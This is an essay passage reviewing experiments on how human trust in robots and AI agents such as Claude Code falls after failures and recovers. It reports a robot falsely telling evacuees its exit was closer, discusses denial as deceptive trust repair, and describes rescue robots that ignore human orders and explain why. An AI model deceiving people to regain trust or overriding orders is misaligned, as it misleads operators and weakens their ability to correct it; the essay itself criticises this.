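Software agents could provide data on far more people than laboratory studies can. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can approve its actions one by one or let it act without asking. This choice is a form of autonomy allocation, and Anthropic can log it.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps versus 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving everything in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

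*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, describes the shift as gradual and suggests that trust accumulates. It also notes that the agent asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may only have been adjusting the settings to their preferences. There may also be a selection effect, because people who lost trust in the agent early are less likely to have reached 750 sessions.

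Slow growth in autonomy fits a model in which successes raise trust in small steps, but it also fits many other models. To test for hysteresis, researchers would need to know which setting a person used before an error, whether they changed it afterwards, and how much good work it took before they changed it back. A search of Anthropic's published data, which did not cover other companies' data, found no figures on this.

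A user who approves each action can still see what the agent is doing, so the evidence depends less on the mode than it does with a pump controller, but this helps only if the user looks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, and the company suspects that many approve by reflex. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently examine some of its work more closely. If users learn more from reading plans than from approving single actions, their trust may depend more on how well the agent plans than on how often its commands succeed.

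The company also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Those users may trust the agent, or they may be tired of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic mode, in which software checks each action instead of the user, the default for new sessions on several plans. Users who never change the settings now give the agent more autonomy, so analyses of later data will have to separate people who chose a setting from people who kept the default.

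## When does trust recover quickly without any repair?

In several experiments, people's trust fell after a failure and returned within one or two successes, although the machine never apologized or explained what had gone wrong. Trust therefore doesn't always recover slowly. It is harder to tell which conditions make recovery quick, because these experiments differ in many ways from those in which trust recovered slowly.

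### Betting on a robot

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people watch online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants staked $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a fair coin, then rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted ratings as positive for bets on the robot and negative for bets on the coin, and called the resulting score, from −5 to +5, perceived reliability.

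The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed by a success. The next two always showed successes. The table gives the average change in the score after the first video, with standard errors in brackets.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 (0.84) | +0.23 (0.69) |
| Freeze: stopped for 15 seconds, then gave up | −2.46 (0.87) | +1.60 (0.70) |
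| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | −1.68 (0.82) | +1.13 (0.69) |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 (0.84) | +0.61 (0.69) |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 (0.90) | +1.93 (0.71) |
| Success without a failure | – | +1.31 (0.71) |

Mistakes did the least damage. A robot that neatly throws away a stapler has at least shown that it can pick things up, and one participant wrote that it was capable but might choose the wrong item. The evidence for a difference between the five failures is fairly weak, though. Violette and colleagues' preregistered test narrowly missed their threshold after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.068). The thermos result is also hard to interpret because 42% of people who saw that video thought the robot had succeeded. The researchers added the stapler and the marker after noticing this.

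When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, the score changed about as much as after a plain success. This may be partly because the bet paid out if the bottle ended up in the trash, regardless of how it got there. The groups were also small, with about 30 people each. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that a slip before a success could have lowered the score by anywhere from zero to about three points compared with a plain success.

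After two more successes, the average score was above its starting level in every group, including the people whose first video showed only a failure. 95% of participants now bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. The people who first saw only a failure still averaged slightly lower, at 3.88 compared with 4.58 for everyone else. But everyone else had also seen one more success, so the gap is not clear evidence of lasting damage to trust.

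Perceived reliability recovered quickly here, even though a plain success raised the score by 1.31 points and a slip lowered it 2.6 times as much. At 1.31 points each, two later successes would have left the score below where it began.

A fair observer who expected little of the robot could react this way, because two successes make up for one failure if she initially expected 67% reliability. Participants placed their first bet before seeing the robot do anything, so many of them probably expected fairly little of it.

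### What does a bet measure?

A bet has a fixed meaning, unlike a trust rating. Someone who wants to keep her money should choose the robot only if she thinks it has at least an even chance of success. She also loses money if she is wrong, which gives her a reason to report what she believes instead of what sounds polite or consistent.

However, the bet alone misses many changes in confidence. A person who lowers her estimate from 95% to 80% still bets on the robot. The confidence rating is meant to capture such changes, but nobody was paid for rating their confidence accurately, so half of the measure is an ordinary rating.

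A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for giving a robot autonomy. In the hospital delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot had to succeed about 87% of the time to be worth sending out alone. Someone could therefore start betting on a robot over a coin flip again long before she should let it make deliveries alone.

A rating can capture things that a bet on success does not, such as whether people feel safe near the robot or think it treats them well. Violette and colleagues chose perceived reliability partly because people can judge it without being vulnerable to the robot or thinking of it as a person. Their participants risked $2 and watched from home, so their quick return to the robot is weak evidence of how soon someone would let it touch them.

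### Two care robots

In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) studied robots that touch people or come close to it. Ten younger adults (median age 26) lay in a hospital bed while one robot wiped shaving cream off their leg with a wet cloth. Another robot fed them with a spoon. Each robot did its task nine times, and participants answered questions about it after every third trial. The first three trials went well. The other six included three deliberate errors, with one or two in each set of three.

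Ratings of the bathing robot's reliability, competence and understandability fell after the first set with errors. After the next set, they had almost returned to their starting level, although the robot was still making errors. Ratings of the feeding robot also fell, but did not recover.

The same people rated both robots, so differences between people can't explain the contrast. Wald and colleagues suggest that the bathing errors may have seemed less severe. That is plausible for the milder ones, in which the robot left some shaving cream behind or smeared it on the mattress. But the worst bathing error was arguably more alarming than the worst feeding error. The bathing robot's arm pressed down on the person's leg until the experimenters stopped it, while the feeding robot's spoon caught on the bowl and flung food at the person.

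Participants may also have got used to the bathing errors once they had seen that nothing terrible followed. Chance could also have played a part. A participant who saw two errors in the second set saw only one in the third, and with ten people, more may have had that order with the bathing robot than with the feeding robot. Their ratings would then have risen because the robot made fewer errors.

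Nine older adults, with a median age of 83, used only the feeding robot, and their ratings did not change significantly. Only four of them said they had noticed an error, compared with eight of the nine younger adults whose answers the researchers could transcribe, and the change in ratings did not differ significantly between the two age groups. These results therefore do not establish that older people forgive robots more readily, or how quickly their trust recovers, since their ratings showed no significant drop.

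### An automated car

Recovery was even quicker in a driving simulator. In one experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while the simulated car drove itself along a highway. They rated their trust on a 7-point scale after each of seven overtaking maneuvers. Shortly before the fourth rating, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. All 31 also experienced two take-overs, in which the car reached a limit of its design and asked the driver to take control.

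| Event | Trust before | Trust just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First take-over, all drivers | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Same point in the drive, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Second take-over, drivers who had the malfunction | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
| Second take-over, drivers who did not | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |

The malfunction lowered drivers' trust by 0.63 points, and one more overtaking maneuver restored it. By the seventh maneuver, drivers who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who had not.

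That one maneuver closed about 35% of the gap between trust and the top of the scale, while the first two maneuvers of the drive had together closed only about 25% for the same drivers. Neither the two-rate model nor Guo and Yang's model lets a success count for more because it follows a failure. Lee and Moray's equation fits better because, on the trial after a fault, it adds back part of the fault's effect. Drivers may have lowered their ratings in the moment without changing their opinion of the car much. In her replications of the pasteurization experiments, Jieun Lee likewise found that error-free running could restore trust.

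The questionnaire may have caused some of the dip. The fourth rating included more questions than the ratings just before and after it, and trust also dipped slightly in the group without a malfunction.

After the second take-over, trust fell further instead of recovering, whether or not drivers had experienced the malfunction. Perhaps the second take-over made drivers see the first as part of a pattern rather than an exception. But drivers gave this final rating along with the extra questions, and there were no later ratings to show whether trust recovered.

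A second experiment, with 47 people and no take-overs, tested the effect of knowing about the car's limits beforehand. Some drivers learned that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. Their average trust at the start was not significantly lower than that of the other drivers (5.19 versus 5.33).

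After the malfunction, trust among the prepared drivers fell only slightly, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among the unprepared drivers it fell from 5.60 to 5.13, then returned to 5.55 by the next rating. The preparation therefore prevented most of the loss, so there was little trust to recover. Drivers who already expect the car to stop occasionally learn less from a stop.

These groups had only 11 or 12 people each, and the prepared drivers got both an explanation and a practice malfunction. Drivers in the first experiment had also practiced with a malfunction, but weren't told what caused it, and their trust still fell by 0.63 points. So the explanation may have mattered more than the practice, though the two experiments differed in other ways too.

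### Did operators go straight back to automation?

Gao and Lee give two examples of operators returning promptly to automation: Victor Riley's work from 1994 and a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. These examples are weak evidence that trust recovers quickly.

Gawron (2019) summarizes Riley's experiments in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, drawing on a later chapter by Riley. Students sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a drifting marker on target, and could hand the sorting to an automatic system. The share of students who used the system did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation throughout the failure.

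People who never stop using a machine provide no evidence about how quickly users return to one. The students also used the automation fairly little to begin with, from 35% under normal conditions to 50% when they were busy. Those who used it may have done so more to reduce their workload than because they trusted it. Raeth and Reising quote Riley as expecting that pilots who could do a task by hand would switch automation back on more slowly than they had switched it off.

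Continued use may also be a mistake. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation misuse, and say it can lead people to monitor the automation poorly. They also say people differ so much in how they use automation that their choices are hard to predict. The third of the pilots who stayed with a failing system may have had reasons that did not apply to the rest.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. The researchers counted how many of the automation's failures people caught.

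After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught far fewer failures than people using automation whose reliability alternated. If ten minutes of good performance had fully restored reliance in the alternating group, those people should have grown careless too. They seem to have stayed watchful, although ten minutes may be too short for carelessness to set in. The study shows how closely people watched the automation, which is a form of reliance, but they did not have to decide whether to switch it back on.

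### What could explain the difference?

Five features might separate quick recovery from slow recovery, but most of the available comparisons are confounded because other things changed along with the feature of interest.

| Feature | Available comparison | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the machine work after the failure | Bottle videos and the building-guide experiment | Task, stakes and measure |
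| Severity | Feeding and bathing robots | Robot, task and kind of error |
| Knowing the cause | Prepared and unprepared drivers | Practice with a malfunction |
| Earlier experience | Bottle videos and the life-support experiment | Task, length, measure and people |
| Rating or choice | Trust ratings and the use of Riley's automation | Task, machine and people |

Only the comparison between drivers comes from a single experiment with randomly assigned groups, and it is more about how much trust fell than how quickly it recovered.

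People probably have to see the machine work again before their trust recovers. People who bet on the coin still had to watch the robot's next attempt, and the drivers were back in the automated car soon after the malfunction. In the building experiment by Robinette and colleagues, people had to choose whether to follow the robot again right after it had guided them badly, so they had no chance to see it succeed first. The warehouse operator can go much longer without seeing a success, because she sees how well the robot works autonomously only when she lets it run that way.

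A brief dip in trust could therefore have lasting effects if software responded to it immediately. If the car had turned off its automated mode whenever trust fell below 5.2, the average driver in the first experiment would have lost that mode just after the malfunction and missed the overtaking maneuver that restored her trust.

But seeing successes is not always enough to restore trust quickly. People watched every attempt by the feeding robot, and their trust stayed low. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, trust recovered slowly even though participants saw a long run of correct diagnoses after an early failure.

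Severity's effect on recovery is harder to judge. Yang found that a failure reduces trust more when it leads to a bad result, but trust could still recover quickly after a larger loss. In the bottle videos, people who had bet on the robot lost the same $2 with every failure, yet a slip reduced trust more than a misplaced stapler. People seem to have cared about what the failure revealed as well as the money they lost.

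Earlier experience may matter because a long good record raises expectations, which slows a fair observer's recovery of trust. The people in the bottle study had no record to go on, the drivers had a practice drive and three maneuvers, and the life-support students had been through training. Recovery was slowest among the students, which fits this explanation. But the number of successes is a poor way to compare recovery across these tasks, because one success in the car was a few minutes of continuous safe driving, while a correct diagnosis was a single event.

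The choice of measure alone may explain some of the disagreement. *Interacting with fallible AI* found a full recovery in people's self-reported reliance but almost none in their trust.

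## What can a robot do to shorten recovery?

Faster recovery helps only if the robot works again. Once the technician has cleaned the warehouse robot's sensor, the operator wastes effort by driving it with the joystick for weeks. But if the sensor is still dusty, she is right to distrust the robot, and it will hit more shelves if it persuades her to trust it.

Someone should therefore test the repair before the robot tries to regain the operator's trust. Suppose the robot gets through an aisle without a collision 95% of the time with a clean sensor and 80% of the time with a dusty one. Its chance of getting through 20 aisles in a row without a collision is then 36% with the clean sensor and about 1% with the dusty one. If it did so in an empty part of the warehouse, that would be good evidence that the repair worked.

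Some remedies raise trust sooner after a failure. Others narrow the hysteresis loop, so that a robot regains autonomy at a reliability closer to the level where it lost autonomy. A remedy that only prevents failures does neither, but it leaves less trust to rebuild.

### Do apologies and explanations work?

Most experiments on trust repair test short messages, such as apologies, explanations, promises and denials, and their results conflict. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) lists three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it didn't. Apologies also vary a lot in what they contain. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts, including regret, an explanation, an offer of repair and a promise. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) suggests that timing, severity and the number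 of earlier failures may also explain the mixed results.

An apology may restore some beliefs about a robot more than others. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered blocks for a foam wall and counted bricks in a storage area. After each failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. The apologies restored 44% of the lost trust in one task and 38% in the other. In the delivery task, they brought trust back to 65.6 out of 100, about its level before people had worked with the robot.

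After the apology in the delivery task, people rated the robot's warmth and communication higher than they had before working with it. Ratings of its competence and consistency had fallen to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. The apology seems mainly to have made people see the robot as pleasant, which is a poor reason to give it control. Every participant got the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. After one failure, 90% would have given the robot another chance, but after two failures and two apologies only 63% would.

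Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, found a similar split. They sent 44 students on simulated military missions with a virtual partner, either a soldier or a robot, that was supposed to steer them around explosives. After an explosion just ahead of them, the partner said either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the quickest route. Each student heard both explanations, on separate missions. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

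| Explanation | Belief about the partner | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chose the quickest route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed its sensor, people regained nearly all the belief they had lost in its good intentions but less than half of the belief they had lost in its ability. When it said it had taken a risk on purpose, they thought it cared about them even less than before. The pattern was much the same whether the partner was the soldier or the robot. As with the apology, every group received an explanation, so belief in the partner's ability might have partly recovered without one.

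### When should the robot speak?

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner) analyzed the choices of 319 people who followed a robot to a meeting room in a simulated office. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out, either by following the robot again or by finding another exit. Of the people the robot had led straight to the meeting room, 71% followed it again, compared with 24% of those it had led on a detour.

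An apology or promise right after the detour made no significant difference. When the robot gave much the same message during the emergency, as people were choosing an exit, they followed the robot about as often as if it had never made the detour. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to do better "this time" is more convincing than a promise about a future occasion that may never happen.

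The evidence on timing is stronger for promises than for apologies, because early and late apologies did not differ significantly. The researchers also excluded people who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards, but they didn't test the groups that received no message. Busy operators may pay less attention than the people who passed this test.

If the result holds for other robots, the warehouse robot should address its collision when the operator is about to choose a mode, perhaps at the start of her next shift. Getting her to let it drive even once could help, because she would then see how it performs and might stop keeping it in manual mode. But each participant in the office made only one choice after the detour, so the experiment can't show whether renewed use lasts.

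Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tracked trust for longer. Their 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot that, halfway through, refused for 30 seconds to come and help. It told half of them only that it was busy, and the rest that it first had to help someone leave the building.

| Message | Trust before the refusal (out of 10) | Just after | At the end of the game | Share of the loss regained |
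|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but people who received it had regained almost all of it by the end. This is the clearest evidence among the experiments described here that a message can speed up recovery, because the experiment had a comparison group and several trust ratings after the refusal.

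The evidence is still modest. With 19 people per group, the difference at the end was significant (p = 0.026), but scores on a longer trust questionnaire fell by similar amounts, 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without. The curt reply may also have slowed recovery in the comparison group. The robot also had a good excuse, and a robot that has hit a shelf doesn't have one. Players needed the robot for some fires and couldn't stop using it, so we can't tell from this game whether explanations narrow the hysteresis loop.

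### What if the robot keeps failing?

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six tile puzzles with a one-armed robot. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. It then carried on in silence, or apologized vaguely and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing, or named its mistake, apologized and corrected it where necessary.

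When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem. A vague apology did about as well as a full explanation and correction. When the robot froze, acknowledging the problem made no significant difference, perhaps because many people thought the robot was still processing.

Tabatabaei and colleagues collected ratings after each puzzle with a failure but not after the successful ones in between. Their results therefore show that acknowledgment limits the loss of trust, but not that trust then recovers faster.

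Repeated failures may limit how much a robot's messages can restore trust. In Esterwood and Robert's experiment, *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologized, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to be trustworthy. Wadley reports in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* that none of these strategies fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. Webb and colleagues point out that trust may not have had enough time to recover between mistakes. People may also have been right not to trust the robot fully, since its three failures gave them reason to expect another.

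A robot that promises to improve and then fails again can lose more trust than if it had said nothing. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe a study by Nesset and colleagues that found this effect. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier work, and adds that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate.

### Should a robot repair trust it doesn't deserve?

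None of these messages made a robot more reliable. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, people's belief in their partner's ability rose after it said a weak sensor had caused its error, although the sensor had not improved and they did not yet know whether the partner's next instruction was safe.

Robinette and colleagues also had the robot tell some people during the emergency that its exit was closer, although the other exit was about equally far away. The message worked, and nobody checked whether it was true. In a real fire, a robot with a poor map could lead people away from a better exit with the same message.

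Designers who choose messages by how much they increase reliance may end up with messages that work equally well for repaired and broken robots. An honest message depends on what has happened to the robot. After a repair, the robot could tell the operator what was wrong, what the technician did and how many test aisles it has since completed. If nobody has found the cause, the robot should say so, even though the operator's trust may stay low. Denial is a standard trust-repair strategy, but a robot that denies responsibility when it is at fault deceives its operator.

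One argument for encouraging trust before a full repair is that manual control may be worse. An operator who hits more shelves with the joystick than the faulty robot does should let the robot drive. But the robot can simply show her both collision rates, which also lets her disagree if a collision by the robot would do more damage.

Promising too early can also backfire. Wadley reports Esterwood's advice that robots should be sure they have mastered a task before they try to repair trust, or they may lose that trust for good.

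### Showing what the robot would have done

The original warehouse operator learns nothing about the robot while she steers it. The robot can help by running its driving software in the background and showing her what it would have done. But if she gives it less credit for successes on the screen than for real ones, a 95% reliable robot can still get stuck in manual mode, as in the worked example.

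The table shows how much depends on this credit. It keeps that example's other assumptions, including that the robot needs a trust of 0.6 to drive. Trust starts at 0.53, just after a failure.

| Share of the gap between trust and 1 closed by a success on the screen | Reliability needed to regain autonomy | Where trust settles for a 95% reliable robot | Aisles until average trust reaches 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
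| No screen | None is high enough | Stays at 0.53 | Never |
| 2% | 95.7% | 0.56 | Never |
| 3% | 93.8% | 0.66 | About 18 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.76 | About 6 |

A good enough screen would both narrow the hysteresis loop and shorten recovery. At 5%, successes on the screen count as much as real ones, and the loop closes. The 95% reliable robot needs only about 2.4% to get out of manual mode, so presenting successes slightly better on the screen could make a large difference.

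The operator might give the robot more credit if she had to predict at each aisle whether it would get through, or if the screen kept a tally of the last few hundred aisles. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* proposes a similar mode for robots that have failed twice in a row, in which they support their answers with photos or confidence scores and ask a person to confirm them. The researchers haven't tested it.

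A search found no experiment that compared operators who could see what a robot would have done during manual control with operators who couldn't. In the driving experiments by Desai and colleagues, every participant could see which way the robot would have gone, so the results don't show whether this helped. Such a display can also be hard to build. Showing the robot's intended route is simple, but determining whether the robot would have clipped a shelf on a route it never took requires a simulation, which the operator also has to trust.

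### Giving autonomy back on safer tasks

The operator could instead let the robot drive first where a collision would do little harm. She would then see real successes, which should narrow the hysteresis loop. However, successes in the easiest aisles may raise her trust only slightly.

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that took objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded with 97% of the easy objects and 75% of the hard ones, which were behind obstacles. It sometimes asked the person to collect an object by remote control. The researchers used data from 33 people to fit a model in which trust is either high or low.

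| What the robot did | Chance that low trust becomes high | Chance that high trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with an easy object | 0 | 0 |
| Failed with an easy object | 0 | 0.71 |
| Succeeded with a hard object | 0.64 | 0 |
| Failed with a hard object | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Asked for help with an easy object | 0 | 0 |
| Asked for help with a hard object | 0.13 | 0 |

In this model, success at an easy task can't restore trust, though failure at one can destroy it. That makes sense if people expect the robot to manage easy objects. The estimates for people with low trust are uncertain (the 0.64 figure has a standard error of 0.27) because the data included few clear cases of low trust.

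A better choice would be a task that is difficult for the robot but where failure would do little harm, such as driving down a narrow aisle lined with empty boxes. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest, as future work, scheduling easy and hard tasks to improve team performance, but they did not test returning autonomy this way.

### A robot that knows when to ask for help

Mangalindan and colleagues used their model to plan when the robot should ask for help. The team earned 3 points if the robot collected an object by itself and lost 4 if it failed. It earned 1 point if the robot asked for help and none if the person interrupted the robot to take over. The planner works as follows:

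1. It starts with an estimate, b, of the probability that the person's trust is high. At the beginning, b is 0.82.
2. After each object, it updates b with the probabilities in the table. The new b is b times the chance that high trust stays high, plus (1 − b) times the chance that low trust becomes high.
3. For the next object, it compares the points it expects from trying and from asking, including the effect on later objects through trust.
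4. It chooses the action with the higher expected total.

The resulting rule is simple. The robot always tries easy objects, and it tries hard ones only if b is above about 0.73. Suppose it fails with a hard object at the start. The new b is

0.82 × 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.12 = 0.57

so the robot asks for help with the next hard object. Each request raises b a little, to 0.63, 0.68, 0.72 and then 0.75. After four requests, it tries a hard object again, provided that it hasn't failed with an easy one in the meantime.

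The planner accounts for future trust, but this seems to make little difference to the threshold. If the person lets the robot try a hard object, the attempt earns 1.25 points on average. People with high trust let it try 94% of the time and people with low trust 43%, so trying earns an average of about 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust. Asking always earns 1 point. A robot that maximized only its expected points on the current object would therefore also switch at a b of about 0.73.

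Asking for help may not be the quickest way to restore trust either. In the model, asking for help with a hard object turns low trust into high trust 13% of the time. Attempting the object does so at least 21% of the time (0.43 × 0.75 × 0.64), even though people with low trust often interrupt. The robot asks for help because doing so avoids interruptions and serious failures.

The rule could produce lasting hysteresis. The estimate of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.17, so the true value could be zero. If the planner used zero and kept the same threshold, b would stay below 0.73 after the first failure, and the robot would ask for help with hard objects indefinitely.

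In a test with 18 new people, each worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 points with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Trust questionnaire scores were also higher afterwards (50.7 compared with 44.9). This is good evidence that the planner improves teamwork, but the researchers did not measure how quickly trust recovered after a failure. Trust may have been higher because the robot asked for help at all, regardless of when.

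A planner can also adjust how much the machine tells people. In *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, Akash developed and tested with people policies that use a model of trust and workload to estimate a person's state and vary a decision aid's transparency accordingly.

### Explaining instead of giving way

Li and Zhang add repair messages to the rule that matches their rescue robots' autonomy to the person's trust. The robots send these messages at the start of a mission or after something has damaged trust. A robot planning to ignore an order might explain why and ask the person to confirm. If it has already lost trust by ignoring one, it might give the estimated probability of danger instead of simply accepting less autonomy.

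This could narrow the hysteresis loop, because a robot that keeps some autonomy while trust is low can show that its decisions were right. It could also shorten recovery if the explanations work as well as they did in the firefighting game.

In Li and Zhang's experiment, teams with these trust-preserving robots prevented a gas explosion in almost every mission, significantly more often than with robots whose autonomy stayed fixed. People also sent fewer commands to the trust-preserving robots. Successful missions took about as long with either kind. All 16 students preferred the trust-preserving robots and rated them higher on trust.

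The experiment can't show whether the messages or the changes in autonomy made the difference, because the fixed robots had neither. Li and Zhang observed that people tended to trust the robots little at first. The fixed robots' autonomy reflected that early trust, so they may have had too little freedom to deal with the gas leak. Li and Zhang also didn't stage a failure and time the recovery, so the effect on recovery remains untested. Two of the students suggested that people should still be able to override the robots or stop using them, and an operator will need that ability whenever her distrust is justified.
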